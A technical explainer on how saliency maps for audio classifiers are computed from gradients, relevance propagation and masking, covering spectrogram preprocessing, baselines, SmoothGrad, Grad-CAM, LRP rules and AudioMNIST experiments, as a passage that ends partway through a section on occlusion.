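# Saliency maps for audio classifiers and their stability under added noise

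## What does an audio classifier receive, and what does a saliency map show?

An audio classifier is a computer program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a recording and returns one number for each sound on a fixed list, such as dog, siren, rain or speech. Engineers use these programs to tag video soundtracks, detect failing machines in factories and find animal calls in long field recordings. A saliency map is an attempt to explain one of these numbers. It is a grid of values, usually drawn over a picture of the sound, that shows how much each frequency at each moment contributed to the number.

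Most methods for making saliency maps come from research on photographs. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits the idea to a 2014 paper by Simonyan and colleagues, who worked with image pixels. Applying these methods to sound takes some care because an audio network receives a picture only in a loose sense. Judging whether a map is right, or whether it should stay the same when hiss is added to the recording, requires knowing how that picture is made.

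### From the waveform to the class scores

A dog barks over traffic in a ten-second roadside recording. The recorder stores the air pressure at the microphone many thousands of times a second, and this list of values is the waveform. *PANNs* (Kong, Cao and colleagues, 2019) converts every clip to a single channel with 32,000 values a second, so this recording becomes 320,000 values. While the dog barks, each value is the sum of the pressure from the bark and the pressure from the traffic.

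The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) brings out the frequencies. It cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, fades each frame in and out with a window function, and measures how strongly each of a set of evenly spaced frequencies is present. For frame $n$ and frequency number $k$,

$$X(k,n)=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1} w(m)\,x(nH+m)\,e^{-2\pi i k m/N},$$

where $x$ is the waveform, $w$ the window, $N$ the length of a frame and $H$ the step from one frame to the next. The frames overlap because the window falls to almost nothing at its edges; as McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, explain, the overlap lets the samples near the edges count as well. Kong and colleagues use frames of 1,024 samples (32 milliseconds) and steps of 320 samples (10 milliseconds). That gives 1,001 frames for ten seconds, and frequencies 31.25 Hz apart, of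 which 513 are distinct.

Each $X(k,n)$ is a complex number with a magnitude and a phase. The magnitude is the strength of that frequency in that frame, and the phase is the vibration's position in its cycle. Delaying a steady 440 Hz hum by half a cycle, a little over a millisecond, shifts the phase by 180 degrees but leaves the magnitudes unchanged. A spectrogram keeps the magnitudes, or their squares, and drops the phase. To turn it back into sound, one must therefore estimate a phase for every bin, as Huzaifah and Wyse (2019) point out in *Applying Visual Domain Style Transfer and Texture Synthesis Techniques to Audio*, or take the phases from the original recording.

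Next comes the mel step, which groups frequencies roughly as the ear does, finely at the bottom and coarsely at the top. The usual conversion is

$$f_{\text{mel}} = 2595\,\log_{10}(1+f/700),$$

with $f$ in hertz. A set of overlapping triangular filters, evenly spaced on the mel scale, then adds up the power in each stretch of the spectrum:

$$S(b,n)=\sum_k H_b(k)\,|X(k,n)|^2,$$

where $H_b$ is the filter for band $b$. Kong and colleagues use 64 bands between 50 Hz and 14 kHz. Spaced by the formula above, the lowest band would be about 70 Hz wide and take in two of the Fourier frequencies, while the highest would be about 1,300 Hz wide and take in some forty. Finally the system takes the logarithm of each sum, often after adding a small constant so that silence does not produce the logarithm of zero. The result is the log-mel spectrogram.

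The 513 values cannot be recovered from the 64 sums. Two different recordings can therefore have the same log-mel spectrogram, and a classifier that receives only the spectrogram cannot distinguish them. *Fréchet Audio Distance* (2018) raises the concern that one widely used network could miss certain distortions because its input has only mel bands and no phase. The same limit applies to any saliency map on the log-mel grid. A high value in the top band covers a range 1,300 Hz wide, so the map cannot show whether a thin whistle or a broad hiss within that range affected the classifier's output.

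Many systems also normalise the spectrogram, which matters a good deal for saliency maps. Outdoor recordings usually hold far more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, so without normalisation the bands reach the network on very different scales. *Audio segmentation based on melodic style with hand-crafted features* (2018) describes the common method of subtracting each band's mean over the training recordings and dividing by the band's standard deviation. Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, subtract a separate mean for each bin. Other systems use one mean for the whole data set.

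After any of these corrections, a value of 0 means average, not silent. Suppose the band around 100 Hz has a training mean of −30 decibels and a standard deviation of 10, and silence is at −100. Average rumble then becomes 0 and silence becomes −7, so setting a bin in that band to 0 to remove the sound actually puts average rumble there.

The network turns the finished grid into class scores. The networks of Kong and colleagues produce 527 scores, one for each class in AudioSet, a collection of some two million ten-second clips from YouTube. For each class, the last layer computes an unbounded number $v$, the logit, and a sigmoid function converts it to a value between 0 and 1, $q = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, which we can read as the probability that the sound is present. Every class has its own sigmoid, so dog and traffic can both score high. Classifiers that must pick a single class use a softmax function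 instead, which makes the scores sum to 1, so raising one class's score lowers the total for the others.

"Class score" can mean the logit or the probability, and the choice affects the map. When a logit rises from 6 to 7, the probability rises only from 0.9975 to 0.9991. A bin can therefore have a large effect on the logit but almost none on the probability.

| Stage | Array for the ten-second clip | Entries |
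|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 320,000 samples | 320,000 |
| STFT | 513 frequencies × 1,001 frames, complex | 513,513 |
| Log-mel spectrogram | 64 bands × 1,001 frames | 64,064 |
| Class scores | 527 classes | 527 |

### Convolutional networks and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer

Most experiments on audio saliency maps use one of two kinds of network. The first, a convolutional network, slides small filters across the grid, and each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. CNN14, the standard member of the PANNs family (pretrained audio neural networks), uses filters that cover three by three cells. Between its blocks of layers it averages neighbouring cells two by two. It does this five times, which shrinks 1,000 frames by 64 bands to about 31 by 2, and a last step merges what remains. VGGish, an older network that Google adapted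 from an image classifier, takes shorter pieces of 96 frames by 64 bands, just under a second of sound. *CNN Architectures for Large-Scale Audio Classification* (Hershey, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2016) describes a training scheme for pieces of this size in which every piece inherits all the labels of its video. A piece that contains only traffic may therefore carry the label "dog", which could lead a network to associate the two.

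*AST* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021) introduced the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, which uses attention instead of stacked convolutions. It cuts a log-mel spectrogram of 128 bands into overlapping patches of 16 by 16 bins, turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers, and adds a code for the patch's position. Twelve layers of attention then let every patch draw on every other patch, however far apart they are in time or frequency. According to *ElasticAST* (2024), the input for a ten-second clip measures 128 by 1,024 bins, which gives 1,212 patches. Starting from a network already trained on photographs, rather than from random weights, raised mean average precision on AudioSet (a measure of ranking quality on which 1 is perfect) from 0.366 to 0.459. Researchers still use both convolutional and attention-based networks as test cases. For example, *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via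 Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on two PANNs models and one AST.

### The saliency map as a function

Write $f$ for the classifier, $X$ for the spectrogram it receives and $c$ for a class. An explanation method is then a procedure $E$ that returns

$$S = E(f, X, c),$$

a grid of the same size as $X$ in which each entry states how much that bin contributed to the score $f_c(X)$. What "contributed" amounts to depends on the method. *Introduction to Computer Vision* uses "saliency map" for one method only, in which the entry is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when the bin changes. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, apply the term to any map that highlights the parts of the input behind a prediction. The wider usage is the handier one, since methods that never compute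 a gradient produce the same sort of grid.

A saliency map can be interpreted only if we know which classifier and which class it was computed for. Becker and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture on recordings of spoken digits, some to identify the digit and others to identify the speaker's gender. When they gave the same spectrogram of a woman saying "zero" to a digit network and a gender network, the two maps differed, as they should, because the tasks require different evidence. Maps can also differ when the task is the same. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) gives an extreme example from images, in which two classifiers are equally accurate but one uses only the left half of each picture and the other only the right. In the roadside clip, one network might rely on the sharp onset of the bark and another on its pitch.

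*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), also about images, points out that a map reflects how the classifier uses the input and need not match human intuition or fall on the object. A map for a sound may likewise mark the background, since background can be real evidence. Hershey and colleagues note that the ambience is itself informative for a class like "Beach". If a network has learned that dogs tend to bark where birds sing, a correct map for "dog" will mark the birdsong.

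A saliency map doesn't show which property of the marked bins mattered. Suppose the map marks the bins around 600 Hz during the bark. The network may have responded to their loudness, their contrast with neighbouring bins, their distance from the next bright row, or the repetition of the pattern a second later. Becker and colleagues' maps for their gender classifier put most of the weight on low frequencies. This suggested that the network relied on the pitch of the voice and its harmonics (the multiples of the lowest frequency in a pitched sound), but the maps alone couldn't confirm it. To test this, they stretched or squeezed the frequency axis of the test spectrograms until the pitch of each voice roughly matched that of the other gender. Accuracy fell to 20.3 per cent. With two classes, this means the network named the opposite gender about four times in five, which is evidence that it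 relied on pitch.

Some properties are not located in particular bins. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study with photographs, found that people who saw maps talked more about legs and tails and less about colour or background. The paper's explanation is that general attributes cannot be tied to single pixels. An audio map would presumably fail to show reverberation, a muffled microphone or a steady rhythm for the same reason.

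### Three differences from a photograph

Both axes of a photograph measure distance, so moving a dog from one corner to another doesn't change what it is. A spectrogram's axes are time and frequency. Moving a bark two seconds later leaves it the same bark, but moving it up the frequency axis may turn it into another sound. For example, if a bark has energy at 400, 800 and 1,200 Hz, shifting everything up by 200 Hz gives 600, 1,000 and 1,400 Hz. These are no longer multiples of the lowest frequency, so a listener would not simply hear a higher bark. A logarithmic frequency scale reduces this problem. One sound can also occupy several separate rows of a spectrogram, as this bark does, whereas an object in a photograph usually fills a connected patch. Hershey and colleagues acknowledged that the axes have different meanings and might call for special designs, but they used image networks with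 minimal changes and these worked well, though good accuracy does not make the saliency maps easier to interpret.

Objects in a photograph also hide one another, so a pixel normally belongs to one thing. Sounds add. Huzaifah and Wyse call this transparency and describe it as the norm in audio. In the STFT the complex values of the dog and the traffic add up bin by bin, and the power of the mixture is

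$$|D+T|^2 = |D|^2+|T|^2+2|D||T|\cos\varphi,$$

with $\varphi$ the difference between their phases. If both have magnitude 1, the mixture can have any magnitude from 0 to 2. A map that marks such a bin does not reveal whether the dog's share of it counted or the traffic's, and this is one reason why explanations of sounds are hard to check.

Most people cannot read a spectrogram, so a saliency map of one is harder to check than a map of a photograph, where a viewer can see at once whether it highlights the dog. Paissan and colleagues describe mel spectrograms as less interpretable than ordinary images. They did not measure this, but other researchers' experience supports it. McLoughlin and colleagues observe that similar sounds are hard to tell apart by eye when they overlap. Becker and colleagues found it difficult to connect their maps for spoken digits to phonemes, the basic sounds of speech,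 even with quiet single-speaker recordings and a network with about 96 per cent accuracy.

### Signal-to-noise ratio

Because sounds add, an experimenter can put a chosen amount of noise into any recording. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) states how much:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}\ \text{decibels (dB)},$$

where the power $P$ is the mean of the squared waveform values. If the signal has power 0.02 and the noise 0.002, the ratio is 10 and the SNR is 10 dB. Equal powers give 0 dB, a hundredfold advantage for the signal gives 20 dB, and negative values mean that the noise is the stronger of the two. To bring the noise in this example up to 0 dB, one multiplies its waveform by $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2.

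SNR uses power averaged over the whole clip. If the dog barks for half a second out of ten, its power during the bark is twenty times its average, so an SNR of 0 dB over the clip is 13 dB while the dog is barking. "Signal" means whatever recording the experimenter started with, so when somebody adds hiss to the roadside recording, the traffic counts as signal along with the dog.

McLoughlin and colleagues report a system for 50 classes of sound that was right 94.8 per cent of the time at 20 dB and 75.1 per cent at 0 dB, the noisier setting. The classifier's answer therefore often changes at 0 dB, and the map probably changes with it.

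## How are saliency maps computed from gradients and relevance?

One way to explain a class score is to work backwards through the network, passing values from each layer to the one before until they reach the bins of the spectrogram. Gradient methods pass back rates of change, while relevance methods pass back shares of the score itself. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) observes that most explanation methods for audio still give credit to parts of the input without explaining what the units inside the network encode.

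Let $x_i$ be the value of bin $i$ and $f$ the score of one class, taken as the logit unless stated otherwise.

### The plain gradient, and gradient times input

The simplest map sets

$$S_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

If $S_i$ is 0.3, raising bin $i$ by a small amount raises the score by 0.3 times that amount. Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train networks, computes $S_i$ for all 64,064 bins of the roadside clip in one backward pass. Many programs then draw the absolute value of $S_i$, which hides whether more energy in a bin would raise or lower the score.

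When each class has its own sigmoid, a map of the probability $q$ is fainter than a map of the logit $v$ but has the same pattern. This is because the chain rule gives $\partial q/\partial x_i = q(1-q)\,\partial v/\partial x_i$, and the factor $q(1-q)$ is the same for every bin. With a softmax, the pattern can change too, because the gradient of one class's probability also contains the gradients of all the other logits. A bin may then stand out on the map for "dog" only because it lowers the score for "siren".

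Raw gradients on a spectrogram tend to look like scattered points. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) explain this mathematically in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. The score, as a function of one bin's value, can be split into slow trends and fast ripples, where "fast" refers to how quickly the score oscillates as the bin's value changes, not to pitch. Differentiation multiplies each ripple by its frequency, so tiny fast ripples can outweigh the trend in the gradient. For example, in $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$, the ripple shifts the score by at most 0.01, but the gradient is $1+10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. Two neighbouring bins with nearly the same value can therefore have large gradients of opposite sign. The paper's experiments used photographs, but the argument also applies to spectrograms.

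Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the bin's own value:

$$S_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

When the score is a plain weighted sum, $f=\sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient for bin $i$ is $w_i$, which is the same for every recording. The product $w_i x_i$ is the amount that bin $i$ adds to the score for a particular recording. Real networks are not weighted sums, so the product only approximates this amount, in some cases very poorly.

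### Saturation and integrated gradients

Suppose a score depends on one bin through $f(x)=\min(x,1)$. The score rises with the bin's value until both reach 1 and then stays flat, as a score for "dog" might once the bark is loud enough. At $x=2$, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though the bin is responsible for the entire score, which would fall from 1 to 0 if the bin's value fell to 0. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which studies text classifiers, calls this problem saturation and notes that gradients may get close to zero for a well-fitted function.

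Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids the problem by collecting gradients along a whole path. It starts from a baseline $b$, an input meant to contain nothing of interest, and moves in a straight line to the real input:

$$S_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

With $b=0$ and $x=2$, the path passes through the values $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance travelled, 2, gives 1, which equals the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. In general, the entries of the map add up to $f(x)-f(b)$. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) calls this property completeness.

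Saturation can easily occur with sounds because one event often appears in several rows of the spectrogram. If either of two harmonics of the bark is enough for the classifier, the score may behave like $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$. With both bins at 1, each gradient is 0, since a small change to one harmonic makes no difference while the other is present. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns ½ to each bin.

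In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps. For $\min(x,1)$, five steps ending at the input give 0.8 and twenty-five give 0.96. Comparing the map's total with $f(x)-f(b)$ therefore shows whether the steps were fine enough. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of brain recordings, used 100 steps.

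The sign of an entry in a saliency map can depend on the method and the baseline. Suppose a classifier's score is highest when a bin has a moderate level, rising linearly from 0 to 1 as the bin goes from 0 to 1, then falling linearly back to 0 as the bin goes from 1 to 2. At 1.5, the gradient is −1, while integrated gradients gives +0.5 from a baseline of 0 and −0.5 from a baseline of 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a related result, that the sign of the averaged gradient in integrated gradients depends on how far the path extends. They conclude that a negative sign need not mean evidence against the class.

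### Silence or an average sound as the baseline

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline for which the classifier's score is near zero, and suggests a black image or noise for photographs. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i-b_i$ is zero wherever the picture is black, so dark objects vanish from the map. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the example of retinal photographs, where a black baseline can assign zero importance to the lesion a doctor is looking for.

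For sound, the two obvious baselines are digital silence, which is a waveform of zeros, and a grid of zeros in the normalised spectrogram, which stands for an average sound. A programmer who leaves the baseline at the default of zero will get the average sound, possibly without meaning to. Take again the band around 100 Hz, and suppose the score rises by 1 for each normalised unit (10 dB).

| Level of the bin | Normalised value | Entry, baseline silence | Entry, baseline average sound |
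|---|---|---|---|
| −100 dB (silent) | −7 | 0 | −7 |
| −60 dB | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| −30 dB | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| −10 dB | 2 | 9 | 2 |

The bin at −60 dB has opposite signs in the two columns, and ordinary rumble at −30 dB gets 7 in one and 0 in the other. Both columns are correct, but one explains why the clip scores differently from silence and the other why it scores differently from a typical recording.

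A classifier may recognise barking partly by the silent gaps between barks. If the baseline is silence, the saliency map assigns these gaps zero, however much the network depends on them. Using the average sound as the baseline avoids this problem in the gaps, but an average of many recordings is steady noise, which a classifier might well label as wind or an engine. It seems sensible to run the classifier on any proposed baseline first and check the scores.

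The path matters too. On a waveform, a straight line from silence passes through quieter copies of the same recording. On a log-mel spectrogram with silence set at −100 dB, bins that start at −20 and −60 dB are at −60 and −80 dB halfway along the path, so the difference between them shrinks from 40 dB to 20 dB. These intermediate spectrograms are flattened as well as quieter, unlike anything in the training data, and the method averages the network's gradients over them.

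*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients with three baselines on 500 photographs, rating the maps with DiffID, a score on which higher is better. The score was 0.156 with zeros, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph, so changing only the baseline nearly doubled it. This ranking may not carry over to sound, but there is no obvious reason why sound should be less sensitive to the baseline.

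Noise can also serve as the baseline. The study of brain recordings compared a baseline of zeros, which it treated as the absence of signal, with random noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor* describes averaging the maps from many noise baselines so that the result doesn't depend on a single draw, but argues that uniform noise is unlike the inputs the network was trained on. For audio, one could shape the noise to match the average spectrum of the training recordings, so that it would at least resemble recorded sound.

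Gradient times input has the same issue, though less obviously. It gives a score of zero to any bin whose value is zero, so on a spectrogram normalised to zero mean, every bin at its average level scores zero.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad treats the scatter of raw gradients directly. It makes $n$ copies of the input, adds fresh random noise $\varepsilon_k$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and averages the gradients:

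$$S_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon_k).$$

In the ripple example, averaging over normally distributed noise multiplies the ripple's part of the gradient by $e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}$. With $\sigma=0.001$, the swing of 10 shrinks to about 6. With $\sigma=0.005$, it almost disappears, leaving the trend of 1.

That makes $\sigma$ an important setting, but it has no natural value. Mehrpanah and colleagues analyse the version that averages squared gradients. Differentiation suppresses slow trends and the noise suppresses fast ripples, so each $\sigma$ lets through a band in between, and doubling $\sigma$ halves the band's centre frequency. They prove that two settings can produce contradictory maps for the same network and photograph. A researcher who tries several values and keeps the map that looks most sensible is therefore partly choosing the explanation.

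When applied to audio, SmoothGrad normally adds noise to the spectrogram bins, which affects them differently from noise in a recording. In the 100 Hz band, noise with a standard deviation of one normalised unit shifts a bin by about 10 dB in either direction, so a silent bin stays at roughly −110 to −90 dB. Real hiss at −50 dB in that band would raise the silent bin by 50 dB and barely change a bark at −10 dB. Averaging over SmoothGrad's noise therefore does not necessarily make a map stable under real hiss.

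Researchers also combine the methods. *Enhancing the analysis of murine neonatal ultrasonic vocalizations* (2024), which studied the calls of newborn mice, ran integrated gradients with 50 steps on five noisy copies of each input ($\sigma=0.1$) and averaged the five maps. The classifier took a decibel spectrogram, a smoothed spectrogram and a measure of time, and its accuracy was 86.8 per cent. Removing the smoothed spectrogram lowered accuracy only to 86.5 per cent, whereas removing the decibel spectrogram lowered it to 38.9 per cent, so the paper draws maps only for the decibel spectrogram. When a classifier has several inputs, it is worth checking which ones it relies on in this way before studying their maps.

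### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass backward through the rectifier $\max(0,v)$, which most networks use. In the ordinary backward pass, a rectifier blocks the gradient if its output was zero. Guided backpropagation also blocks all negative gradients. If $f=\max(0,x_1)-\max(0,x_2)$ and both bins are positive, the plain gradient is $(1,-1)$ and the guided result is $(1,0)$. The maps look cleaner because each layer removes all evidence against the class, but their entries are no longer gradients and so don't show the effect of changing a bin.

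Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a deep layer, usually the last convolutional one. Let $A^k$ be feature map number $k$ in that layer, with $Z$ cells. The method averages the gradient over each feature map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,t}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{u,t}},\qquad L=\max\Big(0,\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

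Grad-CAM then enlarges $L$ to the size of the spectrogram by interpolation, which produces smooth patches without adding detail. CNN14's deep grid is only two cells high. Each cell covers about a third of a second and half of the mel bands, and the two halves meet near 2.6 kHz. A Grad-CAM map from this layer can show that something below 2.6 kHz mattered in a given third of a second, but it can't separate the bark at 600 Hz from the rumble at 100 Hz. The enlarged map shows a soft blob over the low frequencies, which readers may interpret more precisely than the values support.

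Applying the method to an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but the feature maps there respond to simpler patterns and contain less information about the class. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer's 1,212 patches form a 12 by 101 grid, which gives better resolution in both frequency and time. However, attention mixes the patches, so by the last layer a patch's content may come from elsewhere in the clip.

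### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) drops the gradient and divides up the score. It starts with the class score as the total relevance. At each layer, every unit $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ down to the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j,\qquad z_{ij}=a_i w_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to $j$. The fractions for each $j$ sum to 1, so no relevance appears or disappears on the way: $\sum_i R_i=\sum_j R_j$. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, call this conservation the method's central property. It means that the entries of the finished map add up to the class score.

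The basic rule can produce very large values when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to a unit with relevance 1. The denominator is 0.1, so they receive 30 and −29. The epsilon rule reduces these values by adding a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, they become 15 and −14.5, but they sum to only 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. The $z^+$ rule counts only positive contributions, which gives 1 and 0. Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues (2023), in *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification*, use $z^+$ for convolutional layers and epsilon for the final dense layers, which they say gives sparser maps.

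LRP is thus a family of methods, and small choices within it can change the answer completely. For example, the saturated function $\min(x,1)$, for positive $x$, can be built from two rectifiers as $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$. At $x=2$ the units output 2 and 1, so they receive relevances 2 and −1. If the constant −1 inside the second unit gets no share of the relevance, the input gets $2-1=1$, the same as integrated gradients. If the constant does get a share, the input gets $2-2=0$, the same as gradient times input, and the constant keeps the remaining 1. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that LRP, gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero all coincide for a purely linear model, so the disagreement comes from the nonlinearities.

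The most extreme choice is the flat rule, which replaces all the $z_{ij}$ by 1 and shares relevance equally. Colussi and Ntalampiras (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Urban Sound Classification in Driving Environment Using Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, used it on a classifier of ten urban sounds meant to help drivers with hearing loss. Their average maps showed narrow bands for sirens and car horns, wide ones for drilling and air conditioners, and mostly low frequencies for idling engines. These patterns match how the sources sound, but they describe the rule as independent of both model and data, and a rule that ignores the weights and activations can hardly reveal what the network used. They also laid the maps over the spectrograms before interpreting them, so some of the pattern may come from the sound itself. Averaging failed for gunshots, which occur at a different moment in each clip,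 so they examined single recordings instead.

### Waveform, linear spectrogram or mel

One can compute a map for any stage between the waveform and the network, and the choice changes the result. For example, moving from mel bands to the Fourier frequencies inside them magnifies the gradient in quiet bands. The network receives $\log S_b$, where $S_b$ is the power in band $b$, so the gradient for the power $P_k$ of frequency $k$ equals the gradient for the band multiplied by $H_b(k)/S_b$, where $H_b(k)$ is the filter's weight at that frequency (plus a similar term from the neighbouring band, since the filters overlap). Other things being equal, dividing by $S_b$ gives a band with a millionth of another's power entries a million times larger, so the map highlights nearly silent parts of the sound. Multiplying by the input corrects this, because $P_k H_b(k)/S_b$ is the share of the band's power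 that frequency $k$ supplies.

Some classifiers take the raw waveform, and a map of single pressure values is close to unreadable. Vielhaben and colleagues solve this with what they call a virtual inspection layer. They transform the waveform into frequencies and straight back again before it enters the network. The classifier's output stays the same, but the backward pass now has a frequency grid at which it can stop. If frequency $k$ supplies the part $x_{n,k}$ of sample $x_n$, LRP assigns it

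$$R_k=\sum_n \frac{x_{n,k}}{x_n}\,R_n.$$

The parts of each sample add up to the sample, so moving the relevance doesn't change its total. The same method works for the short-time Fourier transform and with the gradient methods.

They then tested the methods on a network that recognised spoken digits from the waveform. Starting from silence, they added features in order of relevance and recorded the average probability of the correct digit. For the same network and recordings, integrated gradients reached 0.34 when it ranked single samples and 0.67 when it ranked spectrogram bins. LRP scored about the same on both, at 0.73 and 0.69. The plain gradient did better than integrated gradients on samples (0.51) but much worse on bins (0.36). They warn that removing features creates artefacts that differ between domains, so the comparison across domains is rough. It still suggests that anyone recommending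 an explanation method for sound should say which domain it applies to.

Networks trained on different inputs may use different evidence. Vielhaben and colleagues trained the same network design twice to tell male from female voices, once on waveforms and once on the strengths of the frequencies. Across 3,000 test recordings, the two sets of relevances had an average correlation of 0.43. The waveform network relied on the voice's fundamental frequency and one or two harmonics. The frequency network relied mostly on the fundamental and, for women, also on a band at 18 to 20 Hz that contains only noise. Some of this difference could come from random initialization, since two copies trained on identical input might also disagree.

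Frommholz and colleagues made a similar comparison on ten urban sounds, with one network trained on waveforms and another on log-mel spectrograms. Their test accuracies were 55 and 54 per cent. For car horns, the most relevant frequency was 791 Hz in the waveform network and 201 Hz in the mel network; for playing children, it was 528 and 482 Hz. On a siren, the waveform network's map followed the rise and fall of the tone, while the mel network's map marked the whole frequency range continuously. Shifting the pitch of sirens by seven semitones lowered the mel network's accuracy by 25 points and the waveform network's by 10, which supports their interpretation that the mel network relied more on pitch. But the networks also differed in design, so these differences can't be attributed to the input alone.

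### AudioMNIST, an early demonstration

The voice and digit recordings in these experiments come from the AudioMNIST data set, which Becker and colleagues published in 2018 with an early demonstration of LRP on sound. The journal version, *AudioMNIST* (Becker, Vielhaben and colleagues, 2024), also covers audible explanations. Sixty people, 12 of them women, said each of the ten English digits fifty times in quiet offices, producing 30,000 recordings that total about nine and a half hours.

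They trained two kinds of network for each task, digit and gender classification. AlexNet, an image network, received spectrograms of 227 by 227 bins, and AudioNet, a smaller convolutional network, received the waveform as 8,000 samples. No speaker appeared in both training and test data. AlexNet reached about 96 per cent accuracy on both tasks and AudioNet about 92 per cent. For gender, they kept only 24 speakers to balance men and women, which left six in each test set. AudioNet's gender accuracy varied by 8.6 percentage points between test sets because it kept misclassifying one speaker.

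LRP produced both sets of AlexNet maps described earlier, the digit maps that were hard to interpret and the gender maps that pointed to pitch. The gender maps suggested a hypothesis, which was then tested with stretched and squeezed spectrograms. This is still a good way to use these methods.

AudioNet's maps gave no basis for such a guess. Relevance fell mainly on samples of large magnitude and, reassuringly, not at all on the zeros that padded each recording. So Becker and colleagues tested the relevance ranking by setting samples to zero and measuring accuracy on digits. Zeroing 1 per cent of the samples at random left accuracy practically unchanged at 92 per cent. Zeroing the 1 per cent with the largest magnitude reduced it to 85 per cent, and zeroing the 1 per cent with the highest relevance reduced it to 77 per cent.

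The comparison with magnitude is valuable because suddenly setting a sample to zero makes a click, and a louder sample makes a bigger click. Any method that happened to pick loud samples would therefore do some damage, and this effect accounts for about half of the drop. In the gender task, accuracy surprisingly began to fall only when random deletion had removed 60 per cent of the signal. Becker and colleagues suggest that AudioNet follows the overall outline of the waveform, which survives as long as enough samples remain in each neighbourhood, but they left testing this to later work.

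## How are saliency maps computed by masking parts of a sound?

Masking methods compute a saliency map by removing part of the sound, running the classifier again and recording how far the class score falls. These methods need no access to the classifier's layers, so they also work on decision trees and on commercial systems that return only a score. Becker and colleagues also masked sound, by zeroing samples of a waveform, but they did it to test maps they had already made.

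The best-known masking methods are occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE, and all four follow the same procedure. They divide the sound into $M$ units, for example stretches of a tenth of a second. They then choose a mask $z=(z_1,\dots,z_M)$, where 1 keeps a unit and 0 replaces it with a fill, and record the class score $h(z)$ of the altered sound. After repeating this for many masks, they average the scores or fit a simple formula to them, which gives one value per unit. Every bin on the map takes the value of its unit.

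*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) describes LIME and KernelSHAP as variants of this procedure, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) places RISE in a common framework with other removal methods. Masking takes more computing time than a gradient map, which needs a single backward pass. Bolaños and colleagues ran the classifier on 3,000 masked versions of each clip.

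### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one unit at a time and takes the drop in the score as that unit's value:

$$S_i=h(\text{all units})-h(\text{all units except } i).$$

The units may overlap. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) slides a rectangle across aerial and satellite images and gives each pixel the average drop over all the positions that covered it. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) does the same with spectrograms of industrial machines.

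Masking each small window in a time-frequency grid separately takes many runs of the model. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026), which explains the output of language models that accept audio, avoids this by removing one frequency band at a time over the whole recording. With 20 bands and 100 time steps, this takes 20 runs instead of 2,000. Another part of the method supplies the timing. The method also sets negative values to zero, so a band whose removal raises the probability of the output word gets the same value as a band that has no effect.

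Removing units one at a time gives misleading values when their effects depend on each other. In the earlier example, the classifier needs only one of two harmonics to recognize the bark. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both a value of 0.

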